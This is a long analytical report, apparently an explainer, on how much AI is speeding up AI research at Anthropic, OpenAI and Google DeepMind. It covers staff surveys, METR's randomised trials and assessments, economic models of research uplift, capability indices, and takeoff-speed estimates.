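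Self-reported gains have since risen. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) cites informal reports from Anthropic staff that they get about 12 times as much done with internal models. The rise from 4 times to 12 in eight months could be due to much better models, but it could also be due to a different group of people answering a differently worded question.

### Agents at OpenAI

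OpenAI has published more about how its researchers use agents. The table combines its September report with figures from its November report, as given in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Agent running time per human workday | 3.1 workdays (mid-August) | 5.7 workdays (November report) |
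| Median daily agent use per researcher, at list prices | over $600 (mid-August) | $2,400 (October) |
| The same for the 90th percentile | over $7,000 (mid-August) | $23,000 (October) |
| Unaided success on tasks of 2–4 human hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Unaided success on tasks of 4–8 human hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |

These totals cover OpenAI's coding agents in general, so they can't isolate the effect of unreleased models.

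An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running, even if the agent spends them pursuing a mistake. Running time can therefore overstate output, though Fortune (2026) described the 3.1 figure as more than three days of "research output" for every day that people work. Running time can also understate output, because an agent may write in ten minutes what would take a person a day. In this comparison, OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including project managers and staff who build infrastructure.

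The dollar figures are what an outside customer would pay for the same use, not what it costs OpenAI. They rose fourfold in about two months, but OpenAI cautions that the rise partly reflects a shift to more expensive models and changes in how the agents work. If a researcher switches to a model that costs twice as much per token, the figure doubles even if the agent does the same work. At 250 working days a year, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000. This is more than the $500,000 salary Davidson mentioned for some research engineers, so OpenAI evidently thinks the agents are worth a lot. But it doesn't pay list prices, and it may be encouraging staff to experiment.

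### How OpenAI judges success

The success rates come closer to measuring useful work. For its September report, OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks researchers gave them, with tasks grouped by how long a person would have needed. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If, for example, 40 tasks out of 100 succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, the reported rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

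OpenAI changed its method for the November comparison, so the rates in the two reports aren't directly comparable. The November rates count only tasks that an agent completed without human intervention. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, took the 25% unaided success rate on tasks that involve code for running finished models to mean that agents "fail 75%" of them. But some of that 75% may have succeeded after a researcher stepped in. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention.

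A doubled success rate doesn't double a researcher's speed. Take the engineer's three-hour task from earlier, with 20 minutes for checking and failures redone by hand. At a success rate of 23%, the expected time is

20 minutes + 0.77 × 3 hours ≈ 2 hours 39 minutes

and at 46% it is about 1 hour 57 minutes. The researcher finishes such tasks about 1.35 times as fast in October as in March. In practice, the gain could be larger, because a researcher can often repair a failed attempt instead of starting again, and can do something else while the agent works.

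Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, and they learn from experience what agents are good at. Suppose agents succeed at 60% of routine tasks and 10% of difficult ones, and never improve. If 26% of the delegated tasks are routine, the overall success rate is 23%. If that share rises to 72% as researchers learn what to delegate, the success rate rises to 46%. Changes in delegation could therefore account for the whole increase that OpenAI reported.

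The bias can also run the other way. OpenAI found that its researchers delegated longer and more high-level tasks as the year went on, which would hide some of the agents' improvement. Grouping tasks by how long they would take a person removes part of the problem, but two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, compared with 25% for serving code. A shift from one kind of work to the other would change the average success rate even if the agents' abilities stayed the same.

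OpenAI also reported evidence that doesn't depend on a classifier. Several teams that held office hours to help researchers with failing experiments saw attendance drop in 2026, and one stopped holding them. Experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August, though researchers had more computing power to run them. This suggests that agents remove obstacles, particularly in troubleshooting, though high-level planning still made up a tiny share of what agents wrote.

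OpenAI also surveyed 101 people about what they would sacrifice to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power. If a team of six with agents is as good as a team of ten without them, the agents are worth

10 / 6 ≈ 1.7

times as many people. That is much less than the 4 in Anthropic's poll, although respondents may have assumed that they could still use older agents, or may have been reluctant to trade away more of their colleagues. The question was hypothetical, but it forced people to weigh the agents against something else they valued.

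Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of AI research and development is done by AI. The Rundown AI reported that Claude led 26% of this work at the company in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Anthropic weights tasks by the human time they take, and Claude provides some of the ratings. By Amdahl's law, if the work Claude led had taken people no time and AI had not helped with the rest, research would have gone only 1.35 times as fast as without AI. Claude surely helped with some of the rest, so the share it led is a poor measure of the total speedup.

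### Cheap extra work

People use a tool more when it becomes cheaper, and much of what they then do is work they would not have bothered with before. METR (2026) tried to separate this effect by surveying 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics, between February and April 2026. It asked them how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI, which measures speed, and how much more value their work now had. The median gain was 3 times for speed but only 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on how METR phrased the question.

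AI can speed up a researcher's work by more than it raises the value of that work. In a hypothetical example, a researcher used to spend 40 hours a week on core research. With AI, the same work takes 20 hours, and the researcher spends the other 20 on dashboards and extra tests that would have taken 200 hours by hand. The week's output would have taken 240 hours without AI, so the researcher is six times as fast. But if an hour of the extra work done by hand is worth only a tenth of an hour of core research, those 200 hours add the equivalent of 20 hours to the original 40, and the week's output is worth 1.5 times as much as before.

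Anthropic describes a real case in which Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026, cutting one class of errors in the company's API (the interface that customers' software uses) by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. But Anthropic says that this sort of work would not have happened without AI. The company evidently didn't think the fixes were worth four years of an engineer's time, so it would be a mistake to count them as four years of progress.

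To avoid inflated answers, Anthropic's poll asked about projects that people would have worked on with or without AI. METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys may still think of the tasks they now do with AI, which would make their answers too high.

METR's survey has its own weaknesses. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and the answers are still opinions. METR looked closely at seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see the finished work of two of them and was confident that both were exaggerating. METR's own employees gave lower estimates than any other group, possibly because they knew how wrong such estimates had been before.

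Reviewing AI-written code uses up some of the time that AI saves. An engineer who can carefully read 300 lines an hour needs 20 minutes to review 100 lines, but 2 hours 40 minutes to review 800. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck, and it now has Claude check every proposed change before it is merged. A retrospective test found that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, so people can't yet leave the checking to Claude.

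The extra code might not save time overall if it were bad, since someone would have to fix it later. Many Anthropic employees thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 but about as good by May 2026, though not all staff agreed.

### What METR's trials found

A randomised trial avoids many of these problems. METR ran one between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed real tasks from their own projects. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI, so any consistent difference in completion time should have come from the AI.

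The developers took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). They believed AI had made them about 20% faster, so their estimate was off by about 40 percentage points.

The trial is now mainly useful as history. The developers used publicly available tools from early 2025, many had little experience with them, and they were working on code they knew very well, so the result doesn't show that AI slows anyone down in 2026. The trial still shows that skilled programmers can misjudge how AI affects their own work, which is why Anthropic discounts its staff poll.

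METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. This time, AI appeared to help:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| From the first trial | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| Newly recruited | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Both intervals include zero, so the results are compatible with no effect. METR also thinks the estimates are too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty.

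Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. AI cuts eight of them to 9 hours each and the other two to 1 hour each, so the total falls from 100 hours to 74, a saving of 26%. If the developer keeps the two tasks that AI speeds up most out of the trial, METR sees only the other eight and measures a saving of 10%.

Other problems added to the uncertainty. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. One developer completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. Others ran several agents at once and worked on something else while they ran, which made it hard to tell how long a task had taken. METR concluded that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data were only very weak evidence of how much.

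METR is looking for methods that are easier to run. METR (2026) took 5,305 records of Claude Code sessions from seven of its technical staff and had a language model estimate how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The estimates ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times the time the staff actually spent. The method doesn't require anyone to work without AI, but it covers only the tasks that people chose to give to Claude Code. It also counts time as saved even when the work wasn't needed, such as building a dashboard nobody needed.

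### The staff survey in Anthropic's risk report

Companies also use surveys like these to judge whether their models are dangerous. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that automating research and development with Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, carried very little risk of catastrophe. It based this partly on a survey of staff who used Opus 4.6.

METR reviewed the argument and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. It thought Anthropic had asked too few people, offered answers that were too coarse and framed the questions badly. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. The surveys in its system cards for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each had fewer than 20 respondents, according to METR, so a single answer changes the result by more than five percentage points.

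METR's more basic objection was that the argument as a whole overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it. Every employee could get twice as much done with a model and still truthfully say that it can't replace a researcher.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It had found in its own tests that Opus 4.6 could not do research and development in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of those fields since its release. Without this additional evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion.

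Such claims are harder for outsiders to check than for METR. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including the survey and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. When METR later examined research at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

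METR recommended larger samples and more detailed answer options. The March poll had a clearly larger sample, with 130 employees. METR has also suggested that companies ask about the value of work instead of its speed, and that they ask managers, who may judge an employee's output more accurately than the employee does.

### From eight times the code to research output

Kwa tried to estimate uplift without relying on anyone's impressions. He started from Anthropic's eightfold rise in code and asked how much more research it would imply. His simplest model is a standard formula in economics, the Cobb-Douglas production function:

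research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of their time that researchers spent on coding before AI. Kwa sets it at 50% and assumes that AI gives no help with anything else. Research output then rises by a factor of

8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

so eight times as much code yields less than three times as much research. Kwa chose 50% because it was roughly the middle of what people he asked found reasonable, and the result depends heavily on it. If researchers had spent 25% of their time coding, the answer would be 1.7. At 70%, it would be 4.3.

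If researchers needed code and other work in fixed proportions, Amdahl's law would cap the gain at a factor of 2. Even infinitely fast coding would only double the amount of code they wrote, and they would have no use for eight times as much. Kwa's formula allows extra code to replace some of the other work. For example, a researcher might test ten ideas quickly instead of spending a day deciding which one is best.

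How easily code can replace other work is therefore important, and nobody knows the answer. Economists measure it with the *elasticity of substitution*, which is 1 in the Cobb-Douglas formula. Kwa tried other values and found that the uplift barely changed:

| Elasticity | Share of time spent coding with AI | Coding speed per hour | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (hard to replace) | 17% | 23 times | 2.75 |
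| 1 | 50% | 8 times | 2.83 |
| 3 (easy to replace) | 95% | 4.2 times | 3.07 |

The results are close because the total amount of code is fixed at eight times the old level. If other work is hard to replace, researchers spend less time coding and have many more hours for everything else, so they must have become extremely fast at coding to produce that much. If code replaces other work easily, they code nearly all day, and a much smaller gain in speed explains the eightfold rise.

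Kwa then allowed for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code, which lowered the range to 2.3 to 2.7. He settled on a central estimate of about 2.5 and thinks the true figure is probably above 2. He presents this as his own opinion, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

One objection is that AI uses more lines to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as wordy as before, the real increase is 4.4 times instead of 8, and Kwa's model gives an uplift of about 1.8 to 2.1. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than this. AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code when output was 2.5 times the old level, so the switch from human-written to AI-written code can't explain most of the later rise to 8.

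Some of the extra code may also be nearly useless. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on each other, and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for one check. His formula already assumes that each additional piece of code is worth less than the last, but it also assumes that researchers divide their time to produce the most research. They may instead write code because it has become fun or their employer encourages it.

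Kwa infers from the eightfold rise in code that code must be fairly good at replacing other work, since sensible people wouldn't otherwise write so much of it. Most of the argument depends on the assumption that researchers are sensible in this way. Someone confident that judgement and experiments are the real bottlenecks could conclude from the same data that researchers are writing too much code.

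These objections can also apply together. If the new code is 1.5 times as wordy and half of what remains contributes nothing, the useful increase is 8 / 1.5 / 2, or about 2.7 times, and Kwa's simplest formula gives an uplift of only 1.6. Anthropic's count also covers everyone at the company who merges code, including people who build products. If the product builders' output grew faster than the researchers', the gain in research would be even smaller.

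Kwa may also have underestimated the gain, because he assumed that AI helps only with coding. If AI makes all other work 1.3 times as productive, his estimate rises from 2.8 to 3.2. The code figures are also an average for the second quarter of 2026, and output was still rising quickly.

These estimates all concern people's work, which is only one input to research. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of research grows with the 0.55 power of researchers' uplift and the 0.45 power of compute. Under this rule, if researchers got 2.83 times as much done with the same chips, research would be about 1.8 times as fast. Doubling its speed would take an uplift of about 3.5. In April 2026 Anthropic put its own acceleration from AI "well short of" a doubling.

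## Has AI progress itself become faster?

AI progress has probably become faster at Anthropic. In November 2026 METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the increase. Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Google DeepMind reported in October that its progress had not sped up significantly.

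### How to measure the pace

A single benchmark can't measure the pace of progress for long, because models soon get nearly everything right. SWE-bench, for example, tests whether a model can fix real bugs in open-source software. Models went from solving a few per cent of its problems to nearly all of them in two years, according to Anthropic, and after that a better model could hardly score higher. Researchers therefore use measures that cover tasks of very different difficulty.

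One measure of AI progress is METR's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, has the model try the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. If a model completes 90% of ten-minute tasks, half of two-hour tasks and 15% of day-long tasks, its time horizon is two hours. The model may need only a few minutes for a two-hour task.

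METR originally found that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. It later added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, and growth since 2024 came out at about tenfold a year, according to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*. That is a doubling every 3.6 months. Anthropic puts the doubling time at about four months. It cites Claude Opus 3, which could do four-minute tasks in March 2024; Claude Sonnet 3.7, which could do 90-minute tasks a year later; and Claude Opus 4.6, which could do 12-hour tasks a year after that. The horizon grew about 22-fold in the first of those years and 8-fold in the second. These figures show no further acceleration after early 2025, though three models are too few to establish a trend.

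In April 2026, Epoch AI tested four measures of AI progress by fitting different curves to each and checking how well the curves predicted data held back from the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 in three of the four. Two straight lines described the data best, one for *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. OpenAI released the first reasoning model in September 2024, when AI agents did very little AI research, so progress can accelerate for reasons other than AI assistance.

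Time horizons have become less useful as models have improved. METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was "at least" 16 hours, because METR had too few longer tasks. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers, argues that the slope of the trend matters more than any one estimate, which is reasonable for the long-run trend. But a recent change in slope depends mostly on the newest models, whose horizons are the least certain. The tasks also have clear goals and are mostly software, so a longer horizon doesn't show that a model has become better at choosing what to research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) similarly concludes from METR's tests of public models that the abilities relevant to AI research are rising quickly and getting harder to measure.

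The main alternative combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's version is the Epoch Capabilities Index, based on a method that Ho and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Each model gets a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, chosen so that the formula

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

matches the published results as closely as possible. Here *a* is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. If *a* is 0.1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, one that is 10 points better scores 73%, and one that is 30 points better scores 95%. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through other models that took both.

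The index has the same limits as its benchmarks. In the example, going from 30 to 40 points above a benchmark's difficulty raises the score only from 95% to 98%, so a few faulty questions can hide a large improvement. If a developer trains its models on problems resembling the benchmarks, the index will also overstate their general ability. Because the zero point is arbitrary, "twice as fast" has to mean twice as many points per year.

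AI companies also track *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any post-training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but misses everything that reinforcement learning adds. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3, yet scored 137 to o3's 149. Since much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, a steady fall in loss could easily coincide with accelerating capabilities.

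### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR had much better information than outsiders normally get. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They conducted about fifteen interviews and saw data on training compute, staffing, AI use and benchmark scores, including scores for unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR took no payment, though it used free access to Claude for its data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

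METR's access had limits. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and partway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR worked from records and interviews and neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models.

The records included the date each model became available to most Anthropic employees. Launch dates can misrepresent the pace of progress because the delay before release varies. If Anthropic finishes two models six months apart, but holds the first back for three months and the second for one, the public sees them four months apart, and progress looks 1.5 times as fast as it was. Internal dates avoid this problem and let METR include models that Anthropic never released.

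METR's published calculation used AECI, Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, and compared its growth before and after October 2025.

| Analysis | Growth since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
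| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times |

The confidence interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out uncertainty from the choice of models and from the assumption about how difficult the tasks are. When METR varied the difficulty assumption, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), adding newer, unreleased models to the public ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and strengthened the case for a lasting change. With public models alone, one could argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that progress then returned to its old pace. Mowshowitz finds that explanation much less plausible once the unreleased models are included.

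The lower figure for all developers is harder to interpret. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might understate its models' abilities, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic may also have progressed slowly before, which could make an ordinary pace look like an acceleration. On AECI, its Sonnet models gained 10 points in the eight months from June 2024, or 15 a year. OpenAI's models gained 22 points in the eleven months between GPT-4o (127) and o3 (149), or 24 a year.

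Not everyone on METR's team agreed with its overall judgement, which also drew on evidence METR couldn't publish. This evidence included important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect information that could speed up its competitors. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check, and METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Outsiders can examine the argument from AECI, which on its own is compatible with a speed-up of only 1.1 times, but they have to take METR's word that the rest of the evidence points to a speed-up of about 2 times.

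### What made Anthropic faster?

Anthropic could have sped up by using more computing power in training or by finding better algorithms sooner. Better algorithms can come from more staff, more experiments or AI assistance, so attributing an improvement to algorithms does not identify who or what found them.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. This fits with what Kaplan wrote in December 2026, that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high.

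Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year, so a developer could match last year's model with about a sixth of the computing power. Outsiders make such estimates by subtracting the effect of computing power from the total improvement. If they overestimate the computing power used for recent models, they underestimate the gain from algorithms. Kaplan's correction therefore suggests that the true gain could be more than sixfold, at least for Anthropic.

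METR found no consensus among Anthropic's staff on how much AI had contributed to the speed-up. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest reason. Another said that people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that they now tried far more ideas. Hiring can explain an acceleration only if hiring itself accelerates, because a research team that grows by the same percentage every year may just offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

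METR concluded that factors other than AI probably had a large effect in late 2025. It thought that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the continuing acceleration, perhaps 80%. On that estimate, if Anthropic's progress had risen from one unit a year to two, it would have risen only to 1.2 without AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) and Bot Mutiny both describe the 80% figure as tentative. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't part of the project, notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the estimate. The evidence outsiders can see is mostly the ruling out of training compute as an explanation and researchers' accounts of running more experiments.

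The AI systems mainly helped people. METR found that they could not yet by themselves make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life". The figures don't separate unreleased models from public ones. Anthropic's staff used both, and a competitor could have bought some of the same help by using the public models.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that METR's explanation leaves out the computing power used for experiments rather than for training the final model. If AI lets researchers test more ideas, the company has a strong reason to buy more chips to test them on. Once Tadepalli accounts for this experimental compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

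Under Greenblatt's rule of thumb, research speed grows with the 0.55 power of labour and the 0.45 power of compute. Suppose AI doubles researchers' output and the company also doubles its compute for experiments. The increase in labour alone would make research 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as fast, and the extra chips would multiply that by 1.37. Together they would double research speed, with nearly half the gain coming from chips.

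Whether this reduces the importance of AI depends on why the company bought the chips. If it bought them because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI was also indirectly responsible for what the chips contributed. If it would have bought them anyway, METR's 80% is probably too high. The objection is hard to dismiss because Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though algorithms have driven most recent progress.

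### The August report and Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. AI must also be a plausible cause of the acceleration, as opposed to growth in compute or other inputs.

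Anthropic wrote in the public version of its August 2026 risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which was less definite. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic considered this more likely too high than too low, but wrote that a speed-up of more than 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

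METR thought that the public version understated the acceleration and that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's wording reflected its best guess, but by stating flatly that the company was below the threshold, it omitted how close and uncertain the estimate was, which readers most needed to know. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

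In early November, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic stated in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. It explicitly did not base this conclusion on its observations of current models. The policy allows this because an expected doubling counts as much as an observed one.

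Cotra reads METR's results as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold in practice. But METR's baseline is the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy's is the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. If Anthropic's fastest sustained pace was 20% above METR's average, twice that average would be only about 1.7 times the policy's baseline (2/1.2).

### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

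In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had been rising at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026).

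About 88% of Google's code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. This figure is compatible with either a small or a large gain in productivity, because an engineer who writes a one-line instruction and one who rewrites half the program both count as contributing, though the first saves far more time.

The above-trend result also has more than one possible explanation. If AI assistance began to speed up research, the first sign would be a model or two above the old trend, but it would be hard to tell from a single model whether the cause was AI, chips or luck. Google's explanation, extra computing power, deserves some weight because the company knew how much it had used. METR ruled out the same explanation at Anthropic after looking at the company's training data over a longer series of models.

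In an interview a few weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). This gives a different impression, but both statements could be true if new ideas are getting harder to find and AI assistance has kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed, or if the company's situation changed between October and late November. Still, an interview remark without figures is weaker evidence than the index, and more frequent releases don't necessarily mean faster progress.

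OpenAI has its own version of the capabilities index. Its November report lists the index as one of three research outputs, along with lines of code changed and experiments run. Of the three, only the index measures the models themselves. In September, OpenAI had cautioned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with its figures for code and experiments, because research has many potential bottlenecks.

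OpenAI's AECI scores were rising quickly even before agents took over much of the programming. GPT-4o scored 127, o1 scored 142.5 and o3 scored 149, all within a year. Most of that rise came with the move to reasoning models. OpenAI's scores would have to rise even faster than they did in that period to show an acceleration from AI assistance.

### Eightfold code, fourfold output and twofold progress

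Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code, its researchers estimated they produced four times as much, and its models improved twice as fast. These figures describe different things at different times.

| Multiple | What it measures | When | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Lines of code merged per engineer per day | April to June 2026 | 2024 |
| 4 | Researchers' own estimate of their output with Mythos Preview | March 2026 | Doing the same projects without any AI |
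| 2 | Yearly improvement of models on well-specified tasks | October 2026 | March 2024 to October 2025 |

In the same article, Anthropic says current code output is eight times that of 2024 and also eight times that of the whole 2021 to 2025 period. The second multiple should be smaller, because output per engineer was already rising in 2025.

Research output grows less than the amount of code because coding is only part of a researcher's job. Kwa estimated that eight times as much code implies about 2.5 times as much research output per person, which is below the staff's own estimate of 4 times.

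A gain in output per researcher, in turn, produces a smaller gain in model progress. If the fourfold estimate is right and the company has no extra chips for experiments, Greenblatt's rule implies that research goes only 4^0.55, or about 2.1, times as fast. Faster research also speeds up only part of model progress, because models improve through growth in training compute too. If algorithms normally become six times as efficient in a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, and training compute grows fourfold (an invented figure), effective compute grows 24-fold.

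An index like AECI goes up by roughly the same number of points each time effective compute doubles, so the contributions have to be compared on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, algorithms provide about 56% of the growth and chips 44%. If only the algorithms speed up, the total pace becomes

0.56 × 2.1 + 0.44 ≈ 1.6

times what it was. Four times the output per researcher has become 1.6 times the progress. If training compute had grown only 1.5-fold, closer to the picture Kaplan gives, algorithms would provide about 82% of the growth and the answer would be about 1.9.

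Cotra makes the same argument in reverse, starting from a doubling of overall progress. She estimates that algorithmic progress would have to become perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to achieve this alone, but uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, the gain in labour has to be the square of that, or about 4 to 9 times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the necessary gain may be about 10 times after months of acceleration. Her calculation assumes that compute for experiments doesn't grow faster than before. If Tadepalli is right that it grew faster, researchers needed less help from AI to double progress.

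The poll compared work with AI to work without any, but METR compared a period of heavy AI use with a baseline period in which AI was already helping. Claude Code had been available to Anthropic's engineers since late 2024, and by the last quarter of 2025 they were merging 2.5 times as much code as in 2024. METR's baseline includes any speed-up that AI had already produced by October 2025, so a comparison with no AI at all could give a figure above 2.

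The dates don't match either. The fourfold estimate is from March 2026, and in April Anthropic still put its overall acceleration well short of a doubling. METR's estimate that models improved about twice as fast is for October. Anthropic's staff informally reported a 12-fold gain that same month, in Slack polls where they voted with emoji on how much the best internal model helped them. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, but the 12-fold gain is the fairest figure to compare with METR's estimate because both are for October.

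## How much could this feedback loop speed up AI progress?

If AI does only part of the research, the speedup is limited, perhaps to 1.3 to 1.8 times when it handles 20% to 40% of the tasks. If AI could do all of the research, progress might keep accelerating without any new chips, or it might start fast and then slow down. Estimates from researchers who have modelled this range from a 10% to a 60% chance of a very large or self-sustaining acceleration, partly because they define it differently. They disagree mainly about whether more AI labour can make up for a shortage of chips for experiments.

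### When AI does part of the research

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson guessed that automating 20% of the cognitive tasks in AI research would make progress about 1.3 times as fast, and that automating 40% would make it about 1.8 times as fast. These were his low and high guesses for the speed-up at the point when AI could do 20% of the cognitive work in the whole economy. He gave a 15% chance that the speed-up would be smaller than 1.3 and a 30% chance that it would be larger than 1.8.

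Both guesses are slightly above the limits that Amdahl's law gives, which are 1.25 times at 20% and 1.67 times at 40%.

Davidson's figures can exceed these limits because Amdahl's law assumes that researchers need their tasks in fixed proportions, whereas extra work by AI can replace some of the other work. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives a more general ceiling:

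maximum speed-up = (1 − *f*)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Here *f* is the automated share and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When σ is 0, the formula reduces to Amdahl's law. When σ is 0.15, the ceilings are 1.30 and 1.82, almost exactly Davidson's figures. His figures are rounded guesses, so the match may be a coincidence, but a little substitution between tasks is enough to explain them. With Tadepalli's own value of 0.61, the ceilings rise to about 1.8 and 3.7.

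Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August 2026. That is within Davidson's range, although leading a task under supervision is less than automating it. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast by October, which is above Davidson's high guess, but AI was not the only cause of the speedup.

### Why automating AI research first shortens takeoff

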